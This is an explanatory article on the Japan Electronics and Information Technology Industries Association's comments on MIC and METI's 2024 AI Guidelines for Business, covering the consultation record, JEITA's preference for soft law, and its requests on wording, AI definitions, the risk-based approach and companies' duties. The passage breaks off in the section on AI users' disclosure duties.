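# JEITA's comments on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

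## What were the AI Guidelines for Business, and how did JEITA comment on them?

The AI Guidelines for Business are Japanese government guidelines for companies that develop, provide or use artificial intelligence. Two ministries wrote them together: the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), whose responsibilities include telecommunications, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The guidelines are soft law, meaning that companies follow them voluntarily and face no legal penalty if they don't. The ministries published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024, after putting a draft out for public comment from 20 January to 19 February. The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA), the trade body of Japan's electronics and IT companies, was one of the 47 organisations that commented.

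### What the guidelines replaced

Japan already had AI guidelines, spread over several documents. MIC had issued AI R&D Guidelines in 2017, with principles for people building AI systems, and AI Utilization Guidelines in 2019, with principles for people using them. METI's Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which reached version 1.1 in 2022, turned principles into action targets with hypothetical examples. The Cabinet Office's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI remain the foundation of the current text.

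The spread of generative AI prompted the merger. On 26 May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory body led by Matsuo Yutaka of the University of Tokyo, pointed to the need to revise the existing guidelines in its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*. In response, the two ministries combined the three older texts into one, as METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024) recounts.

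### How the text works

The guidelines come in two volumes, a main text and an appendix. According to MIC and METI's March overview, *「AI事業者ガイドライン」案 概要* (2024), the main text covers the kind of society Japan wants (the "why") and what companies should do towards it (the "what"). The appendix covers the "how", with methods, company examples, a checklist and references to foreign guidelines.

The main text has five parts. Part 1 defines terms, Part 2 applies to every company in scope, and Parts 3 to 5 each cover one of three business roles. An AI developer gathers data, then trains and tests a model. An AI provider builds the model into a product or service and supplies it. An AI user applies that product or service in its own business, within the range the provider intended. The guidelines do not cover people who use AI outside business, or who gain or lose from it without using it in business.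 They also exclude data providers, and the company that receives the data is responsible for how it handles them.

Part 2 contains ten common guiding principles. Each company is to act on seven of them itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect companies to work with government and the wider community on the other three: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation.

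A separate list of twelve items covers advanced AI systems, meaning the most capable foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) and generative AI systems. The ministries took the list from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in May 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. Providers and users need to follow the first eleven items only as far as appropriate, because some make sense only for developers, but the twelfth, on promoting trustworthy and responsible use, applies to them in full.

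Under the guidelines' risk-based approach, the effort a company puts into safeguards under each of these headings should match how large a harm would be and how likely it is. The ministries did not sort uses of AI into fixed risk classes, although two other business groups, the AI Governance Association and the Japan Association of New Economy, asked them to. The groups gave the example of profiling, which ranges from choosing an audience for an advertisement to deciding on a loan or a job. The ministries answered that the level of risk depends on the model and the service, and left the text general. MIC and METI published the exchange in *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方*, a table of comments and replies. In it, they repeatedly answer that companies should proceed voluntarily, in light of what a system is for, the social setting and their own limited resources.

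The guidelines are voluntary and don't change existing law. Mitsubishi Electric asked why the ten principles didn't include legal compliance, and the ministries replied that it ranks above them because every company has to obey the law anyway. Beyond legal compliance, a company's management largely decides how to use the guidance. NEC, for instance, defined five maturity levels for the 21 action targets in METI's older governance guidelines and used the scores to plan improvements.

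### From working groups to version 1.2

Each ministry used its own experts. MIC relied on its Conference toward AI Network Society, under Sudo Osamu of Chuo University. METI set up an expert group under Watanabe Toshiya of the University of Tokyo to set the broad direction, and a working group to examine particular issues. Boston Consulting Group ran both METI bodies under contract. According to its report, *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業* (2024), the working group met in September, October and December 2023 and the expert group in October and December, while weekly liaison meetings coordinated the two ministries' work. The ministries also sought views from about 100 outside people, including company staff, researchers and members of consumer groups.

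MIC and METI first released the draft in December 2023, according to the timeline in their *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方について* (2024). The consultation followed in the new year. On 14 March 2024 the two ministries' expert bodies met jointly to discuss the comments and a revised text, and on 19 April the ministries took version 1.0 to the AI Strategy Council and published it.

The ministries describe the guidelines as a "living document", and they have issued three further editions.

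| Version | Date | Character |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 April 2024 | First edition, following the public consultation |
| 1.01 | November 2024 | Interim update |
| 1.1 | March 2025 | First year-end revision |
| 1.2 | 31 March 2026 | Year-end revision covering recent technology and business practice |

Kitahama Partners' *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)* (2026) gives the date of version 1.2. MIC's *令和７年度 今後の活動スケジュール* (2026) lists topics for that revision, including new technologies, the description of risks and ways to get more companies to use the guidelines. To encourage use, the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) mentions a draft user's guide and a chatbot under consideration. Version 1.2 was still the latest edition in August 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026). Japan passed an AI Act in 2025, but it contains no penalties and only one of its 28 articles is in substance addressed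 to companies. The guidelines therefore still supply much of the practical detail.

### JEITA and the drafting stage

JEITA presents its members' common positions on regulation, tax and technology policy to the government. Its membership extends beyond Japanese electronics makers. The Legal and Intellectual Property Committee alone had 36 member firms in fiscal 2024, according to JEITA's *法務・知的財産部会 活動概要* (2025). They included Sony, Hitachi, NEC, Panasonic, Toshiba and the Japanese arms of Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and ByteDance. JEITA has also opened full membership to companies from every industry, according to its *2024年度 事業計画書* (2024).

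Two committees do most of JEITA's visible work on AI policy. The Technology Strategy Committee wrote JEITA's general position, *SDGs・Society5.0 実現のための人工知能の社会実装に向けて* (2023), and commented on the European Commission's proposal for an AI liability directive. The Legal and Intellectual Property Committee handles copyright and personal data, and had already commented on version 1.0 of METI's governance guidelines, one of the texts the new guidelines replaced. Either committee could have written the comment on the 2024 draft, since the ministries give only JEITA's name. A dedicated AI project followed in April 2024, according to JEITA's *AIに取り組む団体間の結束を強める交流イベントを開催* (2024).

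There is no record in METI's membership lists of JEITA helping to write the draft it later commented on. Boston Consulting Group names 18 people in the expert group and 11 in the working group, and none is listed as representing JEITA. The working group consisted mostly of practising lawyers. The head of IBM Japan's Tokyo research laboratory sat in the expert group, and IBM Japan belongs to JEITA, but the list gives only his company post.

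Member companies were closer to the process than the association was. On 1 December 2023, before the consultation opened, JEITA (2023) listed "cooperation by member companies in preparing the AI Guidelines for Business" among its members' activities, but did not name the companies or describe what they did. One form of involvement appears in the appendix, where the ministries included, as good examples, accounts of how four JEITA members (NEC, Toshiba, Panasonic and Fujitsu) govern their own use of AI. Some members therefore already knew the text well when the association commented on it.

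### The consultation and its record

The ministries received 3,947 comments, 441 from the 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. These figures count comments rather than people, and "individuals" includes anyone the ministries could not identify as an organisation. MIC and METI estimated that about 60% of all comments concerned copyright, many from people worried that AI companies would train on artists' work without permission. About 20% asked for clearer or fuller wording, and the remaining 20% dealt with general AI policy and other matters. JEITA has no entry in the response table's section on copyright and illegal data. Most of its comments belong to the smaller group that criticised the draft passage by passage.

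MIC's *Solicitation for Opinions on (Draft) AI Guidelines for business* (2024) had said that the ministries would not answer comments individually. They grouped similar comments instead. Each entry in the response table gives a selection of the main comments on one point, the organisations that made them, and a single reply. In many replies, the ministries promise only to keep the comments in mind for future revisions. In others, they announce a change to the text, explain that the draft already covers the point, or defend the existing wording.

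JEITA appears in 20 entries, including one where the ministries misspelt it as "JIETA". In four of those it is the only submitter:

- a request to explain how the ten principles relate to the passage before them
- a proposed reference on fairness
- a request to reorder the list for advanced AI systems
- a request to mark certain items as examples

These four can safely go down as JEITA's own views, at least in the ministries' rendering of them.

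The other 16 are harder to use because the ministries do not mark who wrote which sentence, and the two largest groups contain 11 organisations each. One entry lists JEITA alongside unnamed individuals and no other organisation. It combines a request for a more exact sentence about AI's carbon emissions with the opinion that a sustainable society does not need generative AI. The second comment is very unlikely to come from an electronics trade body, but in most groups the comments are harder to attribute. Seven of the 16 also include Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, whose interests overlap heavily with JEITA's. Nine include Google, Microsoft Japan or Mitsubishi Electric, which belong to JEITA and also filed their own comments.

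In a few cases, the layout suggests which comments JEITA wrote. Five entries contain a comment under the bracketed headings "opinion" and "reason". JEITA is the only submitter of two of these entries and a joint submitter of the other three. JEITA therefore probably wrote the comments with headings in those three as well, though the ministries may have edited the layout. In one of the three, on human judgement in AI decisions, the same sentence appears both with and without the headings. Two organisations probably sent in identical wording, so the idea would not be JEITA's alone even if JEITA wrote the version with headings.

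Elimination is a firmer method. If every other organisation in a group has published its filing, and the sentence is in none of them, it must be JEITA's. This cannot work fully for the seven shared entries that include individuals, because the ministries did not publish individuals' comments separately. Where a sentence in a shared entry cannot be traced to JEITA, we can safely say only that JEITA belonged to a group that raised the point. The replies need the same caution, because a promised amendment may answer only one of four or five comments.

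JEITA's original filing does not seem to be publicly available. JEITA (2023) is a list of the association's AI papers, with links. The edition of 29 February 2024, ten days after the consultation closed, includes JEITA's comments to the US Copyright Office and to Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, but not its comment on the draft guidelines. Two months later, JEITA replaced the draft with version 1.0 among the list's reference links, and the change notes for April, May and June 2024 list no added filing. The response table is therefore the main evidence for what JEITA asked for, but it may leave out some requests because the ministries printed only the "main" comments.

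## Why did JEITA support voluntary guidance?

JEITA had backed non-binding AI guidance since at least February 2021, three years before the consultation. It argued that a single binding law would not suit AI, because the technology was changing quickly and its risks varied widely from one use to another. By December 2023, however, it was also calling for new law where existing rules and guidelines fell short.

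### The 2021 comments to METI

JEITA's committee on personal data gave its reasons in *「我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021), which it sent to METI in response to an interim report on AI governance. The committee agreed with METI that Japan should not introduce a binding law covering every sector. It argued that AI was still developing, so companies should match their safeguards to the risks as the technology changed, and that suppliers of AI systems were already making voluntary efforts. It also noted that a company could cite non-binding guidance when explaining its decisions to its own staff and its trading partners.

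METI had left room for binding rules on particular uses of AI, rather than on the technology itself. The committee agreed, but worried that officials would stretch such rules over time. It also noted that two systems with the same purpose can threaten privacy to different degrees, depending on how each company collects personal data and asks for consent. If a law restricted every system of that type, firms might stop developing even the acceptable ones. The committee therefore wanted any restriction to depend on the result of a recognised privacy impact assessment.

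JEITA also sought guidance instead of limits on camera surveillance. METI's report had said that privacy required limits when cameras all over a city watch the public, even to prevent crime. JEITA conceded that some rules were necessary, but asked METI to write only that operating guidelines needed consideration, so as not to hold back the social benefits of new technology. Such surveillance is one of the more intrusive uses of AI, so JEITA's caution about law extended beyond cases where the risk was small or unclear.

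That September, JEITA's Legal and Intellectual Property Committee welcomed METI's governance guidelines as practical in a second comment, *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」に関する意見* (2021). It asked for help for small firms and start-ups to learn about AI, and for incentives to adopt the guidelines. JEITA had already suggested one incentive in February, that customers choosing an AI supplier could check whether it had a suitable AI policy and followed it. JEITA added that this test should not be so demanding that only a few advanced companies could pass.

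The committee also saw a weakness in soft law. Japanese companies that sell AI in Europe or the United States must obey binding rules there, and the committee feared that those rules would come to govern the companies' work in Japan as well, leaving Japan's own guidelines with little effect. It asked the government to coordinate with the EU and US authorities and to encourage other countries to take account of the Japanese guidelines. However, JEITA wanted only partial alignment. In February it had told METI that ideas such as fairness and transparency differ between cultures, and that Japan should not simply adopt another country's values.

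### The European liability proposal

In November 2022, JEITA welcomed the draft AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI. JEITA (2022) told the European Commission that wide use of AI required well-designed regulation. It cited its own May 2018 recommendations for this view, so it was probably not just being polite to a foreign regulator.

JEITA had reservations about some details of the draft EU directive, which did not define damage. It feared that member states would define the term differently and slow the spread of new products across the single market, so it wanted a clear, narrow definition. It also asked the EU to settle the AI Act first, or at least coordinate the two laws closely, because the directive relied on terms that legislators were still negotiating. JEITA also wanted the directive to require users to install software updates and security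 patches, which would have added a binding duty for users but not for the companies supplying them.

### The December 2023 recommendations

JEITA revised its 2018 recommendations on 1 December 2023, while the ministries were completing the draft guidelines. Much of the English version, JEITA's *Toward Social Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is about promoting AI. For example, JEITA asked for government support for computing power and data, and for changes to the rules on share-based pay that would help companies attract foreign specialists. JEITA gives its view of regulation mainly in the parts on responsibility and safety.

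JEITA argued that developers and providers cannot ensure appropriate use by themselves. It said developers should improve accuracy and consider ethics, providers should inform users and monitor use, and users should check the results and respect other people's rights. JEITA extended this to consumers, whom the guidelines leave out. It had given METI part of the reasoning in September 2021, when it said that customers often choose the training data and decide how to use the system, yet a customer with more bargaining power can push the risk onto the developer. This is a fair point about where harm comes from, but it also suits JEITA members that sell AI to other businesses.

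JEITA noted that AI that keeps learning after release could harm users in unexpected ways. It proposed technical safeguards, such as tools that detect bias in data and systems that record unusual behaviour. Because risks differ between uses, it also favoured separate guidelines for each industry or field, with regular updates.

JEITA saw new law as a safety net for problems that existing laws and guidelines could not deal with. In English, it wrote only that such law "should be considered", but in the Japanese original it wrote that such law was called for. It wanted legislators to follow "agile governance" by expecting the technology to change and writing flexible rules. JEITA therefore preferred guidelines first and law second. It did not say how anyone would decide that the guidelines had failed, so people who completely disagree about whether law is needed today could accept a safety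 net on those terms.

JEITA's recommendations came with an action declaration, in which it pledged that members would fulfil their responsibilities as developers, providers or users, set up their own AI governance and help prepare the AI Guidelines for Business. JEITA also promised to explain AI's benefits and risks to the public and respond actively to consultations in Japan and abroad. The declaration has no deadlines or measurable targets, but it links to examples of members' work, including Toshiba's AI governance statement and NEC's policy on AI and human rights. These examples support JEITA's claim that large companies were already acting voluntarily, but they are weak evidence about smaller firms.

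### Support for soft law in the consultation

MIC and METI name JEITA in their response table as one of 11 organisations that supported soft law. The others include Google, Microsoft Japan, SoftBank, the US Chamber of Commerce and an association of consumer advisers. The table entry contains six comments, none attributed to a specific organisation.

JEITA argues against binding law in general in two of the six comments. In one, it supports a non-binding text on the grounds that generative AI changes daily and excessive legal regulation would obstruct its use and further innovation. In the other, it warns that hard law could discourage companies from developing and using AI, and asks the government to remain cautious about hard law in future. In a third comment, it opposes limits on AI training but accepts limits on use. In the rest, it mostly praises the draft's scope, clarity or practical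 value.

JEITA had made similar arguments in 2021, but that does not prove it wrote either of the first two comments. The request for continued caution would even be slightly at odds with the safety net JEITA had proposed two months earlier.

### The case for binding law

Many creators, publishers and individuals wanted binding rules instead. In the response table, some commenters called for penalties for copyright infringement and for legislation in place of guidelines. An entry from a creators' group and individuals includes a demand to ban generative AI entirely or to license its use. The Osaka branch of the Buraku Liberation League, which campaigns against discrimination towards a historically outcast community, asked for sanctions on people who use AI output to incite discrimination.

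Publishers' associations and lawyers who fight online piracy focused on training data. They appear in an entry arguing that a company infringes copyright if it trains AI on works from a site it knows, or should know, is a pirate site. The entry cites an estimate that manga piracy sites caused about ¥381.8 billion of damage in 2023, but this figure doesn't measure any additional harm from AI.

People who wanted binding law argued largely that the harm had already begun. Individuals described artists who had stopped working after other people used AI to copy their style or impersonate them. Someone who does this deliberately is unlikely to follow voluntary guidance. One commenter proposed starting with stricter rules than necessary and relaxing them after watching other countries, which is roughly the reverse of JEITA's approach.

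JEITA's arguments only partly answer these concerns. Rapid change is a good reason to make rules easy to revise, but such rules can still be binding, as JEITA itself accepted in 2023. The point that risk depends on use is a strong argument against a single law for every sector, but a much weaker one against a narrow ban on, say, impersonation. The claim that broad rules deter companies is plausible, but the supporters' comments in the response table include no figures on the size of the effect.

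Voluntary guidance may also deter companies. JEITA shares one entry with Google, two other industry groups and individuals. One comment in that entry is that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as compulsory in practice, while foreign companies do not. If so, most of the burden falls on careful Japanese firms.

On copyright, the two sides also disagreed about what the law should say, so making the guidelines binding would not have settled their dispute. The ministries replied that the guidelines already ban training with illegal data because they require companies to obey existing law. That ban doesn't help creators who object to training that is currently legal. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows AI developers to use works as training data without permission, within limits. JEITA's *AI 時代における知的財産権に関する意見* (2023), submitted to the Cabinet Office that November, said that this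 article needed no amendment because it had contributed greatly to AI development.

### What companies and the public told researchers

Some JEITA members were more open to binding law in private. The evidence comes from *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (2024) by Ogawa Ryo, a legal scholar who worked on it with the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives. In early 2023, Ogawa interviewed people at ten companies from JEITA's technology policy committee and at three medical start-ups. NEC supported the research and invited the JEITA companies, but its staff did not take part in those interviews.

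Seven of the 13 companies said they supported regulation in proportion to risk. Six worried that strong legal rules could hold back innovation, but three said rules could push companies to innovate. Four wanted regulation of how companies manage the safety of AI, and four wanted independent certification, partly because it would protect their reputations. Two favoured a legal list of banned purposes. Companies were more resistant to legal standards for accuracy, which four thought technically difficult to set or meet. These numbers count only the companies that raised each point, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

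Ogawa suggested two reasons for the contrast with JEITA's public support for soft law. First, the guidelines cover accuracy as well as management, and companies would find the accuracy provisions hard to accept as law. Second, the interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves. A company's official comments are likely to be more cautious, because publicly calling for some regulation may help bring about a law the company dislikes.

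Both explanations are reasonable, but Ogawa offers them as conjecture. The interviews took place a year before the consultation, so the interviewees were not commenting on the draft. The contradiction may also be smaller than it seems, because JEITA's December 2023 position already combined guidelines with law as a fallback.

Ogawa also surveyed 1,000 members of the public. About 55% leaned towards firm regulation and monitoring by government or industry bodies, and 12% towards leaving matters to companies. For AI used in hiring, lending, criminal sentencing and cancer diagnosis, around 40% chose government guidelines as a safeguard, while 20–30% chose law with sanctions. This preference for guidelines over law could partly support JEITA's position. But respondents wanted the government to have companies follow those guidelines, and fewer than 10% thought that companies' own policies were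 enough. When asked why regulation was necessary, about 40% answered that companies would not comply without it.

### The 2025 AI Act and later guidance

Parliament passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). Under the Act, companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures. In *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (2026), the law firm White & Case sees no major break with the earlier soft-law policy. In December 2025 the government added guidance under Article 13. MIC's 2026 white paper describes it as encouraging voluntary action through a risk-based and agile approach.

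Much of this resembles what JEITA had asked for in 2023, but its opinion of the Act is hard to establish. The Cabinet Office's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) lists JEITA among 38 organisations that commented on the interim report behind the bill. In March 2025, JEITA added the report and the bill to its list of reference links without giving a view on either. JEITA does not seem to have published a statement on the Act as passed or on the December guidance. It is also unclear whether a law without penalties would count as the safety net JEITA had in mind.

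JEITA's other recent statements suggest that its position has changed little. At a 2025 meeting in Ottawa between G7 technology associations and government officials, an NEC employee representing JEITA called trust the biggest issue for AI in Japan, according to JEITA's *TECH7官民会合*. In January 2026, JEITA's *IT/エレクトロニクス産業の競争力強化と日本の勝ち筋* called for stronger development and use of AI. In February 2026, JEITA published *会員企業によるAI倫理に関する取組*, a collection of members' voluntary work on AI ethics. It repeated that users and consumers share the responsibility.

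JEITA's clearest recent objection to new obligations concerns copyright. When the government was considering how to encourage payments to rights holders, JEITA warned in *「知的財産推進計画 2026」の策定に向けた意見* (2026) against making contracts compulsory in practice where the law already allows AI training without permission or payment. It accepted that contracts could be useful elsewhere, but was concerned that official encouragement could become an obligation without any change in the law.

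## What did JEITA say about wording, definitions and risk?

JEITA's concern that official encouragement could become an obligation also shaped its comments on the draft guidelines. Eleven of the 20 entries that name JEITA are about how strong the draft's language is, how it defines AI or how it treats risk. The ministries promised an amendment in response to five of these. They took note of the other six, sometimes with an explanation, although a comparison of the texts shows a few changes there too.

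### Legal duties and voluntary action

One of JEITA's requests concerns a sentence in the preface about companies that work across borders. Because laws and attitudes to AI differ from country to country, MIC and METI wrote in the draft that such companies should act in line with local laws and stakeholders' expectations. In the guidelines, "stakeholders" includes anyone whom the use of AI might affect, directly or indirectly. The same "should" applied to both laws and expectations, so a company that ignored a campaign group's wishes would have fallen short in the same way as one that broke the law.

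JEITA and Keidanren, the only submitters of this entry, asked the ministries to split the sentence. They proposed that companies "should" comply with local law, while a response to stakeholders' requests "is expected" of them. They reasoned that a company must obey the law but can use its own judgement about what stakeholders want. MIC and METI accepted the proposal almost word for word. The new sentence also replaces the draft's "expectations" with "requests". JEITA and Keidanren gave no reason for this change, but it narrows the sentence, because people can have expectations that they never express to the company.

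The change does not appear in the provisional English translation, MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024), where companies still "should obey local laws and fulfill stakeholders' expectations". The translator may have reused the sentence from the English version of the draft. The ministries refer readers to the Japanese text for accuracy, but a foreign company that relies on the translation would miss the distinction JEITA and Keidanren had asked for.

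JEITA also belonged to a group of six organisations that wanted milder language throughout. The group proposed replacing "should" with "it is important to" or "is expected to", since the guidelines are soft law. It also proposed adding phrases such as "within reasonable limits" and "as necessary" to the main recommendations. It wanted the ministries to stress more strongly that the text was not binding, and to explain how much they expected of companies under each provision. The proposal to replace "should" resembles JEITA's request on local law, so JEITA may well have written it, but any of the other five could have had the same idea.

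The ministries amended one sentence in response. In the draft, every business working with AI was to recognise that it had a duty to use AI to improve human society. One commenter thought this went too far. The sentence in version 1.0 no longer mentions a duty, but it still states that businesses "should" recognise how much AI affects society and "be conscious of using it to develop human society better".

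The ministries did not say why they left the other verbs unchanged. In both the draft and version 1.0, they used a rough scale of strength. They mostly kept "should" for human rights, existing law and harm to people, and used "it is important" for matters such as fairness and security, and "is expected" for education, fair competition and innovation. Replacing every "should" would have removed the strongest term from that scale. It would also have removed JEITA's own distinction between obeying local law and responding to stakeholders, which depends on "should" being the stronger term.

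### What counts as AI?

The ministries acknowledge that AI has no agreed definition. They treat it as an abstract concept that includes AI systems and software that performs machine learning. They define an AI system as a system that works with some level of autonomy and contains software that can learn. For reference, they also include definitions from the OECD and the Japanese standard JIS X 22989, which follows an international standard.

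The OECD's definition, unlike the Japanese ministries', does not require an AI system to learn. The system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, so a program that reaches conclusions from hand-written rules could count as an AI system for the OECD but not for the ministries.

JEITA was one of eight organisations listed in one entry as asking for a clearer or more international definition of AI. Some of the comments favoured adopting the OECD's definition, while another accepted the differences for now but wanted the guidelines and the international standard to converge. The OECD request may not have been JEITA's, because BSA (2024), an association of software companies, made it in its own filing, arguing that a shared definition would help companies adopt the guidelines. Another commenter noticed that the ministries had defined AI partly as "AI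 systems", which is circular unless the reader knows that a separate definition of AI systems follows.

The ministries replied only that they would consider these comments in future revisions, but in version 1.0 they added "defined below" after "AI systems", which deals with the circularity. They kept their own definition alongside the other two.

A second entry on the same subject, the one in which the ministries misspelt JEITA's name, includes a request to explain why they had quoted the Japanese standard's definition of AI as an academic discipline, namely research and development on AI systems. The complaint is reasonable, because a description of a research field does little to help a company work out whether its product counts as AI. The ministries answered that they had included the definition for reference because it was the one in the standard, and they kept it.

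The same entry includes an objection to the example of an AI model, which is a straight line fitted to data, y = 3 + 7x. It is easy to see how such a model gets from x to y, so it is a poor illustration of AI that people cannot explain or predict. This example also stayed in version 1.0. Six organisations share the entry, and the ministries do not say whether JEITA wrote either comment.

More organisations, 11 including JEITA, commented on the definition of advanced AI systems. The separate list of twelve items applies to what the ministries call "the most advanced AI systems". Commenters asked whether this phrase meant all generative AI, including image generators that existed before ChatGPT, and what it covered besides generative AI and foundation models.

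JEITA proposed limiting the term to the most capable models that carry a high risk of harm. BSA made the same proposal, arguing that companies could then concentrate on the systems with the greatest effect on people instead of taking on extra responsibilities for low-risk uses. The ministries declined, replying that they had taken the definition from the Hiroshima AI Process and wanted it to be able to include generative AI and advanced systems that did not exist yet. In version 1.0 they added a note giving the source but left the definition unchanged. A narrower Japanese definition would have departed from a text that Japan had just negotiated with the rest of the G7. However, the reply leaves unclear whether an ordinary generative AI product is among the "most advanced" systems.

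### How should the guidelines deal with risk?

JEITA appears in two entries on the risk-based approach. One, shared with seven other organisations and some individuals, concerns a figure on the basic ideas behind the guidelines, where the ministries had written that they "adopted" the approach. A commenter preferred to say that the text mainly set out goals for companies to reach through the approach. The ministries changed the caption to refer to directions for companies' safeguards based on the risk-based approach, and MIC and METI were still using this wording in July 2025.

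This was a very small concession, because the body of the December 2023 draft already contained the same phrase about the direction of companies' safeguards, and the ministries only changed the figure to match. They made no promise on JEITA's other points. JEITA said the risk-based approach is really a balance between risks and benefits, and that the ministries should say so. It also said they had not explained how the category of advanced AI systems relates to risk. A more advanced system is not always riskier. For example, a company might use a very capable model to tidy up meeting notes and a much simpler one to decide who gets a loan.

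The second entry is more critical. In its longest comment, the writer complained that the ministries had not applied the risk-based approach to the common guiding principles at all, because companies appeared to have to follow them regardless of the level of risk. The writer said this would make law-abiding companies too cautious and would be unworkable for start-ups with few staff. The remark about Japanese companies treating guidelines as compulsory comes from this comment. The writer wanted the ministries to add that companies should first identify the risks and then act only as far as they thought necessary.

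JEITA probably did not write this. The Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body that shares the entry, alone submitted a comment elsewhere that makes a similar complaint and opens with the same phrase about the common principles as a whole. JEITA may have written a much friendlier comment in the shared entry, calling the risk-based approach useful and asking for more concrete examples in future. That comment uses the same verb to make its request as JEITA's comment on carbon emissions, but this is weak evidence because the verb is common in such filings.

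The ministries noted the comment but did not commit to any change. In version 1.0, however, they moved their reminder that companies should act voluntarily and within their resources. It had been in the section before the common guiding principles and is now directly above the first principle, where readers are less likely to overlook it. The ministries gave no reason for the move, but it partly addresses the complaint. The proposed amendment would have gone further by letting each company decide whether it needed to do anything.

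In its filing of 19 February 2024, the last day of the consultation, BSA objected that the ministries had listed examples of risk in the appendix without clearly separating high-risk from low-risk uses. The same objection appears in the entry on the description of the risk-based approach, so it probably came from BSA rather than JEITA. BSA proposed a different solution, in which the high-risk group would include systems that decide whether someone is eligible for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. Companies that develop or deploy such systems would assess their possible effects and state publicly that they had done so. The ministries put this detailed proposal in a separate entry that does not name JEITA.

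There is no sign that JEITA wanted such a list. In 2021 it told METI that systems with the same purpose can differ in their privacy risks, which is an argument against classifying systems by purpose. But JEITA was discussing legal restrictions at the time, and a voluntary list would do less harm if it included an acceptable system. Both associations thought assessments were useful, but BSA wanted them for uses already on the list, while JEITA wanted them before any restriction applied.

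BSA's list would probably have been easier for a small company to use, because the company could quickly see that a loan-screening system needed more work than a translation tool. But officials would have had to keep the list up to date, and a careful lender would have faced the same extra steps as a careless one. In the March 2024 appendix, MIC and METI instead expect each business to work out where it needs to concentrate its safeguards and where it needs none.

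Later editions give companies more help with this, without dividing uses into high and low risk. MIC's *AI 事業者ガイドライン（第 1.01 版）(案) 別添（付属資料）*, a draft appendix for the 2025 edition, adds a table that classifies examples of risk, including biased output, leaks of confidential information and job losses. Another table matches the risks with the common guiding principles and possible safeguards. The draft also says that companies need not deal with every risk immediately, since some require action by government or society as a whole. This partly addresses the 2024 complaint about excessive demands. MIC kept the basic account of the risk-based approach in the main text of the 2026 edition.

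### Smaller corrections and the revision process

Only JEITA asked the ministries to state how two passages in Part 2 are connected. The first introduces the ten principles in a few paragraphs, with each one underlined, and the second gives detailed guidance on them under ten headings. JEITA pointed out that many people would read the guidelines, and the ministries explained the connection in a footnote to version 1.0.

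JEITA also asked the ministries to clarify a comparison of carbon emissions. The draft appendix mentioned a claim that emissions from the electricity used in AI development were dozens of times "Americans' annual emissions". JEITA said this seemed to compare the world's AI development with the entire United States, which it considered unrealistic. The ministries changed the comparison to the annual emissions of one American.

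That correction removed the absurd reading but answered only half of JEITA's question, because it is still unclear whether the emissions come from developing a single model or from some larger amount of work. The ministries kept the corrected comparison in the draft appendix for 2025 without clarifying this.

JEITA, Keidanren and the Japan Association of New Economy share an entry on the benefits of AI. In that entry, one commenter asked the ministries to explain what companies gain by following the guidelines. Another wanted a passage about people using AI to raise their productivity to also mention creativity and scientific discovery. The ministries took note of both requests. In version 1.0, the matching sentence in the preface still mentions only productivity. The draft appendix for 2025 describes the benefits more fully, including wider use of AI in medicine and drug discovery, though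 the ministries did not adopt the proposed wording. The preface already said that companies would become more competitive and gain business value if they paid attention to how society judges their efforts.

Finally, JEITA and four other organisations commented on how the ministries would revise the guidelines. The ministries had promised a "living document" but had not explained how they would collect opinions and use them in revisions. The comments include requests for a minimum frequency of updates and for consultation before each one. The consultation request is probably not JEITA's, because it appears in almost the same words in another entry that two of the other four organisations signed and JEITA did not.

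The ministries again said they would consider the comments later. In the December draft, they had put off deciding who would carry out revisions. In a footnote to version 1.0, they named the two expert bodies that had worked on the text and said they would adjust the review system as circumstances changed, but still gave no timetable. In July 2025, MIC and METI described the pace as about one or two updates a year but had not fixed a frequency.

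## What did JEITA ask to change in the duties of developers, providers and users?

Besides commenting on wording and risk, JEITA joined eight entries about what companies should do in practice, such as what to tell other people and when a person should check the AI. The December 2023 draft gave each role its own duties on top of the common guiding principles, under 12 headings for developers, 11 for providers and seven for users. The table shows the main ones.

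| Role | Safety and fairness | Information for other people |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Collect training data properly, look for bias in data and algorithms, set a safe range of use | Keep records for later checks, tell providers about risks and possible bias |
| AI provider | Stay within the developer's range of use, monitor the system for bias | Document how the system works, write terms of service, explain proper and improper uses |
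| AI user | Stay within the provider's range of use, enter accurate and fair data, take responsibility for acting on the output | Tell stakeholders the results used in business decisions, run a contact point for queries |

MIC and METI based this division largely on how much each company can control. Developers can change the model, so the ministries wanted them to consider in advance how others might use it. Users control much less and may need the provider's help when asked to explain an output.

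### Telling people about decisions made with AI

JEITA's most important request concerned AI users. Under the consultation draft, a company that used AI output in a business decision was to tell "relevant stakeholders" the result. The ministries used this term for anyone directly or indirectly involved in using the AI, including people outside business. In December they had limited the duty to stakeholders who needed the result, but the sentence that commenters quoted during the consultation doesn't include this limit. A retailer that used AI to forecast demand could have read that sentence as telling it to share its forecasts with suppliers and customers.

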